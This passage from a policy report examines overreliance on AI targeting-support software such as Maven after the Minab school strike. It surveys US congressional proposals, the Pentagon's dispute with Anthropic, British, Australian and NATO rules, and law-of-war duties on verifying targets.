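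The military is also expanding autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The plans are weak evidence about decision-support systems, since drones and targeting software are separate programmes, but they make it less likely that the Pentagon is quietly becoming more cautious about military AI in general.

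### The restrictions that did happen

In September 2023 the Space Force told its personnel to stop using web-based generative AI on government systems unless they had specific approval. Its chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, praised the technology's potential but worried about cybersecurity and what would happen to the data people typed in. The pause cut off several hundred users of one commercial platform. That same month the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial language models for operational work, partly because of security and partly because users needed to check their output.

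These restrictions applied to chatbots rather than to Maven, and overreliance was at most a secondary reason for them. They also didn't last. The Air Force, whose department includes the Space Force, launched an experimental chatbot in June 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform with commercial models, to about three million military and civilian staff. Once the Pentagon could run the models on networks it controlled, the main objection of 2023 no longer applied. The Navy's other point, that people must check the output, still applies.

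Special operators in Somalia came closer to cutting back on AI in targeting when they disconnected Project Maven's first models, but they were only one unit, and they were rejecting models that worked poorly.

Central Command has not announced any change in how it uses Maven since the strike in Minab, though it may have made some in secret, such as blocking recommendations that rely on old records or telling staff to look up recent images before approving a building as a target. The refilled civilian-harm positions are the only relevant change anyone has reported, and ProPublica's sources connected them to the needs of the campaign rather than to lessons from the school strike.

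The other candidate is a new version of Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it. Just Security was still arguing in late July about what the update should contain, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. A new directive wouldn't necessarily be stricter. Trump ordered it as part of a policy to speed up AI adoption, and *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. But NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review of the directive, which could help the rules keep up with the software if officials use it that way.

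### What Congress has proposed

The defence authorisation act that Congress passed for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its use, according to LawAI, a research group on AI and law. The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. These assessments could eventually produce the error rates that are missing from public debate, but the act doesn't restrict the use of AI in the meantime.

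The committees went further in their drafts of the 2027 act, which they approved in June 2026.

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 10 June | 5 June |
| Method | Writes requirements into law | Tells the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 |
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Also names AI that supports or recommends decisions on using force |
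| Level of detail | High | Lower, with more left to the Pentagon |

Liang reports that under the Senate version, people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it uses to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another provision would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton also want the Pentagon to assess whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

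The record of near misses would be especially useful. At present, if an analyst notices that Maven has recommended a school and removes it from the list, nobody outside that headquarters may learn of the mistake. A hundred such reports might show that errors are more common when records are old or the weather is bad. The developers could then fix the cause, and other headquarters could watch for similar errors.

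The Senate version urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is far from a demand to cut back. It also relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work against an adaptive enemy, in a year when the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House version is vaguer but deals more directly with software like Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, specifically including target development and weaponeering. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called it a "big change". He said a human planning staff with varied expertise has built-in checks, but worried that AI may weigh the same factors in a way nobody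 can follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that these systems need congressional oversight but thought the hard part would be loosening the restrictions in time as the software improves.

The strongest version would combine the House committee's coverage with the Senate committee's detail. But neither committee seems to have proposed limiting how many targets a headquarters may approve in a day. Commanders could satisfy a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a very quick approval, since neither the directive nor Congress has clearly defined the phrase.

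Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If they are right, a law that only requires approval would change little. Requiring enough staff to check the targets would address the problem more directly, but it would also slow the military down, and such a law would be much harder to pass in a Congress that wants more AI.

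In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final act. The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. One section covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of the office's annual reports, which could make some test results easier to obtain. The bill was not yet law on that date, so the new provisions on AI in targeting were not binding.

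### When suppliers set limits

Two companies have tried to limit the military's use of their AI. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven and arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. Management replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The employees thought better image analysis would help drones kill people, however the contract described it. Maven's later development suggests they were right about where the work was heading. Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

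Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had founded the project, defended it. He said that better analysis of drone video could save lives, and accused Google of a double standard because it had an AI centre in China. The project continued under Palantir and grew from video analysis into a system that can recommend targets and weapons. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and ten months later its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

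The dispute with Anthropic was about narrower limits and led to a much harsher response. Anthropic had let the military use Claude on classified networks, including in Maven, but insisted on contract terms against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company did not object to the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or operational planning.

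The Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Officials said they had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as already illegal. They objected to a private company deciding what an elected government could do within the law. They also feared that a supplier might switch off or alter a model that soldiers depended on in battle. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere in an operation and could not change a model after delivering it to a classified network.

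Both sides had a point. A commander can't easily plan around software whose supplier may forbid a use at short notice, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old or unclear, and the supplier probably knows more than its customers about how its model fails. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in the two uses, which makes it harder to see why it couldn't accept terms forbidding them. Its best answer is that the principle mattered more than these terms, because another supplier might later forbid something it did need.

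When the talks collapsed in late February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage and untrustworthy suppliers. Liang calls the government's actions "unprecedented" and coercive. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in northern California temporarily blocked the designation under one law, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

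Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said in an interview at a defence industry conference in September that the designation therefore still stood. He called the appeals court the more important of the two courts and expected its ruling within a month or two. Michael, who represents one side of the litigation, also accused Anthropic of choosing the California court because it would be sympathetic.

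The administration then used NSPM-11 to make a repeat less likely. The White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must also bring in models from several suppliers more quickly.

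According to Michael, about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, and all of Maven's had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success. But relying on one supplier was a real weakness, as he admitted, because the Pentagon would have been stuck if that company had fallen behind.

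Using several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't make analysts less dependent on the software. Suppose an analyst asks Maven to summarise 40 reports on a building and reads only the summary. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with ChatGPT, the analyst still reads only a summary, and still has as many targets to review and as little time for each. Reliance would fall only if the analyst read more of the reports or had a better way to test the summary.

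Accepting Anthropic's terms would not have reduced this kind of reliance either. The company wanted to keep Claude out of weapons that attack without human control, but a person formally approves the targets Maven recommends. Claude was reportedly part of Maven during the opening strikes on Iran, a day after the Pentagon announced the designation, and Anthropic's two limits did not forbid that use.

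Changing models can make overreliance worse for a while. Users who have worked with one model for a year may have learned that it confuses dates or leaves out doubtful sources. The next model may get the dates right but make other mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, so users keep checking for the old ones. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by running both models on the same old target folders and telling users how their errors differ. Michael's public remarks were about speed and users' preferences, which don't show which model makes fewer mistakes.

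## What rules have other armed forces and NATO adopted?

The United Kingdom and Australia have internal rules on military AI that cover intelligence and decision-support software as well as weapons. The US directive on autonomous weapons apparently does not cover such software. NATO has broad principles and now runs its own version of the Maven Smart System. None of the main British, Australian or NATO policy documents names automation bias, sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or limits how many targets a headquarters may approve. Israel, Ukraine and China have published much less about how officers should treat a machine's advice.

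| | United Kingdom | Australia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Joint Service Publication 936, Part 1 (2024) | Policy settings for responsible use of AI (2026) | Principles of Responsible Use (2021) |
| Does it bind? | Yes, where it uses "must", with room for exceptions | Yes, inside the defence department and the forces | It is a shared commitment and a baseline for members |
| Who accepts the risk of a system? | Depends on the risk, up to ministers | The system's "Accountable Officer" | Nobody specified |
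| Testing | Across the intended conditions, and again after updates | In proportion to risk | Throughout a system's life |
| Training for users | Required | Required, in proportion to risk | No specific requirement |
| Intelligence tools | Covered | Covered, but one agency has its own framework | Covered |
| Automation bias | Not named, but training should help users calibrate their trust | Not named | Not named |

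### The British directive

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It lists object recognition in surveillance images and tools that develop courses of action among the software it covers, so it would clearly cover a British equivalent of Maven. Ordinary office software is exempt if the risk from its output is low.

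The requirements are less strict than the word "must" suggests. A cover note calls them "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The second part of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory.

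Who approves a system depends on how risky it is. The service or other large organisation running the project approves systems with minor or moderate risks. Those with major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with the gravest risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Every large organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check. The UK Defence Journal reported that all the major organisations had appointed these officers by 2025.

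These officials approve software but do not authorise strikes. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that authority over strikes comes from other documents. A Targeting and Effects Directive defines what forces may target and who can take which decisions, and ministers and senior officials make the most sensitive decisions themselves.

The ministry's risk rating could hide overreliance because it uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team wants to introduce software that nominates targets, and its main safeguard is an officer who checks every nomination. The team assumes that the officer will catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 out of 50 wrong nominations will get through. If a hurried officer catches only 40 per cent, 30 will get through, and someone more senior should perhaps have approved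 the project. The directive requires teams to involve users in testing but doesn't specifically require them to measure how many of the software's errors those users catch.

The rules on testing the software are more demanding. Developers must show that it works in the conditions it is meant for, including realistic difficult cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new. Units must keep checking that conditions match those of the tests. These rules address a problem the US Air Force found when its experimental program was used with a new sensor. The program was right about a quarter of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence.

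The UK Ministry of Defence also comes close to describing overreliance, though it doesn't use the term "automation bias". It warns that plausible but wrong output from language models may mislead people into poor decisions. It says those who plan training should consider users' need to "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions". This is more useful than just mentioning automation bias, because it gives instructors a goal for the training.

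Two of its recommendations are relevant to the kind of mistake that led to the strike in Minab. First, when software advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information and where each one came from. This should reveal when a map and a target folder both rely on the same old database entry. Second, when AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert in the subject should do additional checks on its output. Both are worded as "should" rather than "must", so a headquarters in a hurry could skip them without breaking a compulsory rule.

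A British rule requires clear labels on documents and images made with the help of AI. If staff keep the labels on information they copy, an investigator should find it easier to tell whether AI was used in a strike than US Central Command did after the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

### Britain's plans for faster targeting

Britain is expanding its use of AI in targeting while it puts these rules into practice. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support tools over four years for Asgard, an Army programme to find and attack targets at longer range, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The Army had already taken a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, according to the parliamentary research office POST. Asgard is part of the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect sensors,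 decision-makers and weapons across the forces.

Commanders outside Britain also want speed. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing each one for 12 minutes would take 600 hours a day, or 60 people working ten hours each. A large headquarters could provide them, but only if it plans for those people when it buys the software. The same researchers warn that legal and ethical checks can't make a targeting cycle faster, the UK Defence Journal reported. Commanders who want both speed and checks will have to save time elsewhere in the process.

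Another of the directive's standards could weaken as the pace rises. When AI replaces human decisions, its developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is sensible for a single decision. But if analysts and a program are both wrong about 2 per cent of targets, and the program proposes 3,000 a day where the analysts proposed 300, wrong proposals rise from 6 to 60 a day.

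### Australia's accountable officers

Australia's rules are newer and much shorter. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) cover warfighting, office functions, and the agencies that handle defence intelligence and satellite imagery. The Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts communications, follows its own ethical framework.

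The policy requires an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for a system at each stage of its life. The officer must document and formally accept the system's risks and limitations, and explain them to the next Accountable Officer before handing over. The officer also chooses how people will control the system, for example by approving each action or by supervising, and ensures that users are trained in proportion to the risk. The policy also requires other controls, including testing and post-incident reviews. Weapons that contain AI require early legal advice on whether they need a formal legal review.

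Clear accountability could reduce overreliance if the Accountable Officer passes on useful facts. An analyst could use an entry such as "misses about half of vehicles under snow" to decide when to look again, but not one such as "performance may vary". The Australian policy requires officers to communicate limitations but doesn't specify how precise they must be. Unlike the British policy, it also doesn't require higher-level approval for riskier systems, though other Australian procedures may do so.

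An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, argues that these principles don't yet tell a commander what to do. It describes an Australian officer who receives a target recommendation at 2.47 am. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's analysts, whom the officer has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The software reports a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser. The officer asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, and has to invent a procedure on the spot.

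The scene has no date or place, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it describes a real gap, because forces that fight together will often use each other's software. The policy makes the officer accountable for the decision without explaining how to check a recommendation from someone else's system. One remedy in the article is for the legal adviser to ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This is a good question, but often nobody may be able to answer it in 90 seconds.

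Under the British directive, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that another country's AI meets British policy before British forces use it. This check could keep a bad system out of the headquarters, but it wouldn't help the officer on duty judge a particular recommendation. An ally may also be unwilling to share its test results.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to every type of AI, including intelligence tools, and are a baseline for member countries, some of which already had their own principles. The members committed to following the NATO principles, but the text doesn't specify who approves a system or what happens to a country that ignores them.

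The "bias mitigation" principle addresses unintended bias in data and in how people develop and use AI, such as bias against people of a particular gender or ethnicity, rather than automation bias. The principles most relevant to overreliance are reliability, which requires tests for clearly defined uses, and governability, which requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. A headquarters could satisfy both principles even if an officer approved everything a well-tested program proposed.

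NATO revised its strategy in 2024 and listed accountability in human-machine teams among the issues that deserved attention. It also called it vital to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, still presents the 2021 principles and the 2024 strategy as current. It also describes a plan for members to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months.

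A review board is supposed to turn the principles into practical tools. Under its terms, project leaders inside NATO periodically assess their own compliance, and NATO's staff will have to meet a certification standard once the board issues it. The standard will be optional for member countries. The board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to adoption. Self-assessment is a weak check on overreliance, because a leader whose project depends on quick approvals has little reason to look for rushed decisions.

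Guidance elsewhere in the alliance is more direct. A non-binding handbook from the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, identifies automation bias as a risk that could contribute to misidentified targets, and recommends human oversight and rigorous validation.

### NATO's own Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from its communications agency, NCIA. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. A NATO board has also cleared it to run on the classified network, but this clearance concerns security and isn't evidence that the system's recommendations are accurate.

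All the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, now use the system, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026). It has more than 10,000 users, and the American colonel who leads the project, Arnel David, told a trade magazine that he expects the use of AI to increase in all of NATO's warfighting commands (SIGNAL Media, *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). NATO is therefore relying more on such software, whether or not that amounts to overreliance.

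The same article describes a control that doesn't depend on people staying alert. If a country shares an image but marks it "not for targeting", NATO can attach a tag that stops the image from appearing in its targeting tools. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, said that "you can't even make the mistake anymore". Here the tag enforces a country's conditions on its own data, but a similar tag could keep a target record out of the list until someone had checked it against a recent image. That would be more reliable than an alert that a busy officer can dismiss.

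NATO's plans are more worrying. Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising NATO's forces, is developing a project called Next Generation Targeting. It is meant to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and more than halve the time between receiving information and making a decision. The command also expects it to "shrink staff sizes and enable them to track and validate more targets".

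If NATO halved a staff that had 12 minutes for each of those 1,000 targets, those who remained would have six minutes for each. Six minutes might be enough if the software saved enough clerical work, but NATO would have to test this. The project would also build the rules of engagement and legal thresholds into the software, so reviewers would see targets that had already passed an automated legal filter and might reasonably expect to find nothing wrong.

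The command says human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority". It planned experiments for June, September and October 2026, which were a good opportunity to measure how many wrong targets the smaller staffs would catch.

### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel has described its procedures mainly in response to criticism. Its military said in 2024 statements about Lavender, quoted by The Cove, that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". On paper, its requirement that analysts independently verify each target is stricter than anything in NATO's principles. But it works only if analysts have the time and sources to follow it, and the anonymous accounts of hasty checks suggest that some did not. The Cove's article points out that even if the procedures were adequate, Israel had not documented them well enough for independent reviewers to confirm it.

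In Ukraine, people generally still make the decision to strike. Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukrainian military AI for CSIS in 2025, described the growing use of software for navigation and for recognising targets. With many semi-autonomous drones, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the video and the software steers the last part of the flight, when jamming might cut the connection. The pilot has a picture to judge, as the cadets in the West Point experiment did, while an officer who approves a building as a target from a database entry has none. The pilot's picture may still be poor, and there may be only seconds to study it.

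In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that humans are nominally in the loop in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but that automation bias, incentives and the systems' opacity undermine their control. This is plausible when staff have to approve long target lists quickly, but less convincing when a Ukrainian pilot can see one tank and decide whether to attack it, so the three wars probably need separate assessments.

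Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts also worried about whether military AI was trustworthy enough to use. China's armed forces nevertheless expect AI to speed up command decisions in future wars, so their officers may face the same pressure as American officers to accept its advice. The articles don't establish what rules a Chinese headquarters follows or how often its staff reject a recommendation.

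### Taking a system out of use

The British directive has the clearest rule on withdrawing a system. If a system is causing severe harm, the forces must halt its use safely until they can manage the risk. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. NATO's principles require only that people be able to switch a system off, and the Australian policy requires a review after an incident.

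These rules would work better for faulty software than for overreliance. Suppose a program performs as it did in tests, with 5 per cent of its nominations wrong, but its reviewers have stopped looking for the errors. Because the software is still within its bounds, the forces would have to act on the rule about severe harm, perhaps after people had died. To notice the problem sooner, they would need to monitor the reviewers' performance as well as the AI's, but the British directive specifically requires only monitoring of the AI.

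None of these policies records a case in which a force withdrew or restricted an AI-DSS because people relied on it too much. They are rules and plans, not histories of incidents, so such a case could have occurred without appearing in them. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Project Maven's first models because the models worked badly, not because of overreliance. A closer parallel is the 2003 restriction on US Army Patriot crews, who had trusted the software too much and shot down two friendly aircraft, although Patriot is a weapon rather than an AI-DSS.

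## What do the law of war and international talks require?

The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether a person or a program proposed it. They still have this duty if they choose to attack quickly. Lawyers disagree about when a failure to check becomes a crime. No treaty deals specifically with AI decision-support systems. The 2023 Political Declaration urges states to train people to guard against automation bias, but it isn't binding. The Geneva talks might one day produce binding rules, but the talks concern autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems.

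### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but lawyers widely regard its core targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* applies these rules to the strike on the school in Minab.

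Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so what the building was ten years earlier doesn't matter. When in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school or a house, the commander must presume that it is civilian.

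The protocol doesn't express doubt as a percentage. If software reports 90 per cent confidence that fighters are using a house, the law doesn't specify whether the other 10 per cent is enough doubt to rule out an attack. The score may also be badly calibrated. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on such probabilities erodes duties to judge each case individually. The safest approach is to treat the score as a reason to investigate further.

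Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether a commander has broken this rule depends on the harm they reasonably expected, not the harm that occurred, so an attack can break it even if no one dies. Bad data can therefore make the test very easy to pass. An officer who believed that the Minab school was an unoccupied military building would have expected almost no civilian deaths. Just Security points out that the question is then whether anyone took enough care over the estimate.

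The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. It is the most important rule for overreliance on AI because it covers how commanders reached their beliefs as well as what they believed.

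The duty to take precautions continues during the attack. Just Security reports that there were three missiles at Minab and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils who survived the first. The UN mission counted two missiles. If staff had programmed the later missiles in advance and nobody reassessed the site between strikes, that could be a separate failure to take precautions.

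### What counts as feasible

What is feasible depends on the conditions, time and resources available. In Just Security's view, the standard requires at least that target data be reasonably current. The United States would find it hard to argue that checking the Minab school was impractical, because the building was in a fixed place, US forces could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school.

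The amount of checking that Maven's recommendations require can vary greatly with the target. If Maven recommends attacking a missile launcher that may fire within five minutes, the officer may have time only to look at live drone video. If it recommends attacking a building that has stood for decades, staff can compare the building's record with a recent image, search public sources and ask the agency that wrote the record when anyone last reviewed it.

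AI arguably also raises the standard, because it makes more checks practical. If a platform can put last week's satellite image next to a target record in ten seconds, a commander can hardly claim there was no time to compare them.

A legal review does not necessarily satisfy the duty. US doctrine places military lawyers throughout the targeting process, but Just Security notes that a lawyer who relied on the same outdated classification would have missed the error at Minab.

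### Does a fast attack excuse a quick check?

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that a high tempo does not release armed forces from any of these duties. This seems right, at least when the attacker sets the tempo. A headquarters that lists 1,000 targets for the first day, leaving only a few minutes for each, has caused its own shortage of time.

A commander could reply that speed has military value because hitting many sites at once may stop the enemy from moving or firing its launchers. Lawyers generally accept that military considerations affect what is feasible. That is a fair argument for attacking launchers and aircraft on the first day. It is much weaker for a building that forces could have attacked on the second day, and it doesn't explain why staff couldn't have checked the building during the weeks of planning before the war.

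The law also leaves commanders some discretion over what is "feasible" and what harm is "excessive". These standards could loosen as quick approvals become normal. To prevent this, an investigator could ask what staff could have checked if the headquarters had approved fewer targets, instead of comparing them with equally rushed staff.

### When an honest mistake becomes a breach

A strike can break the law of war, and an officer can commit an offence under national law, without either act being a war crime.

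| | What someone must show | Application to Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of distinction | The attack was directed at a civilian object. The US view excuses a reasonable belief, held in good faith, that the target was lawful | The building was a school, so on the US view the dispute is about whether the belief was reasonable |
| Breach of precautions | Those responsible left out feasible checks | Probably the easiest breach to establish |
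| War crime | Intent and knowledge, or recklessness on a broader view | Disputed |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member wilfully or negligently failed in a duty they knew about or should have known about | Possible, if investigators can link the failure to a particular person |

On the US view, an honest mistake can therefore be lawful, but only if the belief behind it was reasonable. Just Security argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, though it may reduce blame. Human Rights Watch concludes that the United States broke the law at Minab and says the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

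Sources disagree about the state of mind that makes a violation a war crime. Just Security reads the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, as requiring intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. The United States has not joined this treaty, but most of its allies follow it. Human Rights Watch counts a serious violation as a war crime if someone committed it deliberately or recklessly. Woodcock and Dorsey think that using information known to be outdated is arguably reckless.

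An officer who approves a recommendation without checking it rarely wants to kill civilians. If the officer never considered that the software might be wrong, that is negligence. If the officer knew of a serious risk and approved the target anyway, it may be recklessness. Overreliance would almost never be a war crime on Just Security's reading, but the worst cases could be on Human Rights Watch's.

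Just Security, writing when only the inquiry's preliminary findings were known, thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' errors unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. If senior officers bypassed the warnings that CNN later reported, this strengthens the case that they failed to take precautions, and perhaps that they were reckless. But those warnings concerned old data in general, so they may not be specific enough. The UN mission took a harsher view, finding a probable war crime.

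Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had raised doubts about the school. This argument is less convincing, since a US official told AP that those doubts never reached the people who developed the targets. It is stronger for the general problem of old records, which many people in the system reportedly knew about.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But that offence applies only to uniformed service members, so a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged, or an engineer who designed the software without a check for old data, could not be charged with it.

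A government can owe redress even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch writes that a state responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. A credible allegation of a serious violation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate, according to Just Security.

### Does existing law suffice?

States disagree about whether new technology needs new law. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It wanted each state to decide how people should control such weapons. Austria replied that states need legal clarity, because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Both states were discussing autonomous weapons, but their arguments also apply to decision support. The United Nations' *Seventh Review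 Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* contains a transcript of the exchange.

The legal analyses of Minab partly support Russia's position, since lawyers could identify probable breaches without any special rule on AI. Existing law is probably adequate for judging a strike afterwards, but it gives little practical guidance before a war on how to staff and run a headquarters that uses Maven. It doesn't specify how recent an image must be, how many of a system's recommendations may be wrong, or how many targets one officer may review in a day.

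Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them, but it is unclear whether this includes decision-support software. Blanchard and Bruun report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks it does if the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. On that reading, states that have joined the protocol would have to review a system like Maven. Such a review could find faults in the software's design, but it could easily miss overreliance that develops after a year of use.

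### What states have agreed so far

Several sets of talks cover military AI. Those that clearly include decision support have produced only non-binding texts.

| | Is it binding? | Support | Does it cover AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Nearly 60 states by October 2024 | Yes |
| REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) | No | 45 states, but not the US or China | Yes |
| UN resolution on military AI (2025) | No | 167 states in favour, 5 against | Yes |
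| UN resolution on autonomous weapons (2026) | No | 163 states in favour | Not directly |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | About 100 states want binding rules | Not directly |

The United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. Under one clause, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Those people would include an officer who approves Maven's recommendations. The clause is more direct than the main British, Australian and NATO policies, but it doesn't call for states to measure whether the training works. A state could comply by showing its officers an hour of slides, without testing whether they had become better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

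REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, began in The Hague in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, focused on turning principles into practice, according to HCSS (2026), a Dutch research centre. The outcome document from REAIM (2026) addresses decision support, recognising that AI can support "more timely and better-informed decision-making" but also brings risks. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only about a third of the countries at the summit signed at first, and that the United States and China did not. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The number of supporters has since grown to 45, including Britain, Australia and Ukraine but not Russia or Israel, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*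 (2026).

### The UN resolutions on military AI

The UN General Assembly can recommend rules but can't impose them. In December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but now objected that the text might lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of military AI.

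The resolution provided for little more than informal exchanges in Geneva and a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States met for three days in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they discussed Maven's use in Iran and software that recommends courses of action, so these exchanges dealt with decision support more directly than the Geneva weapons talks do.

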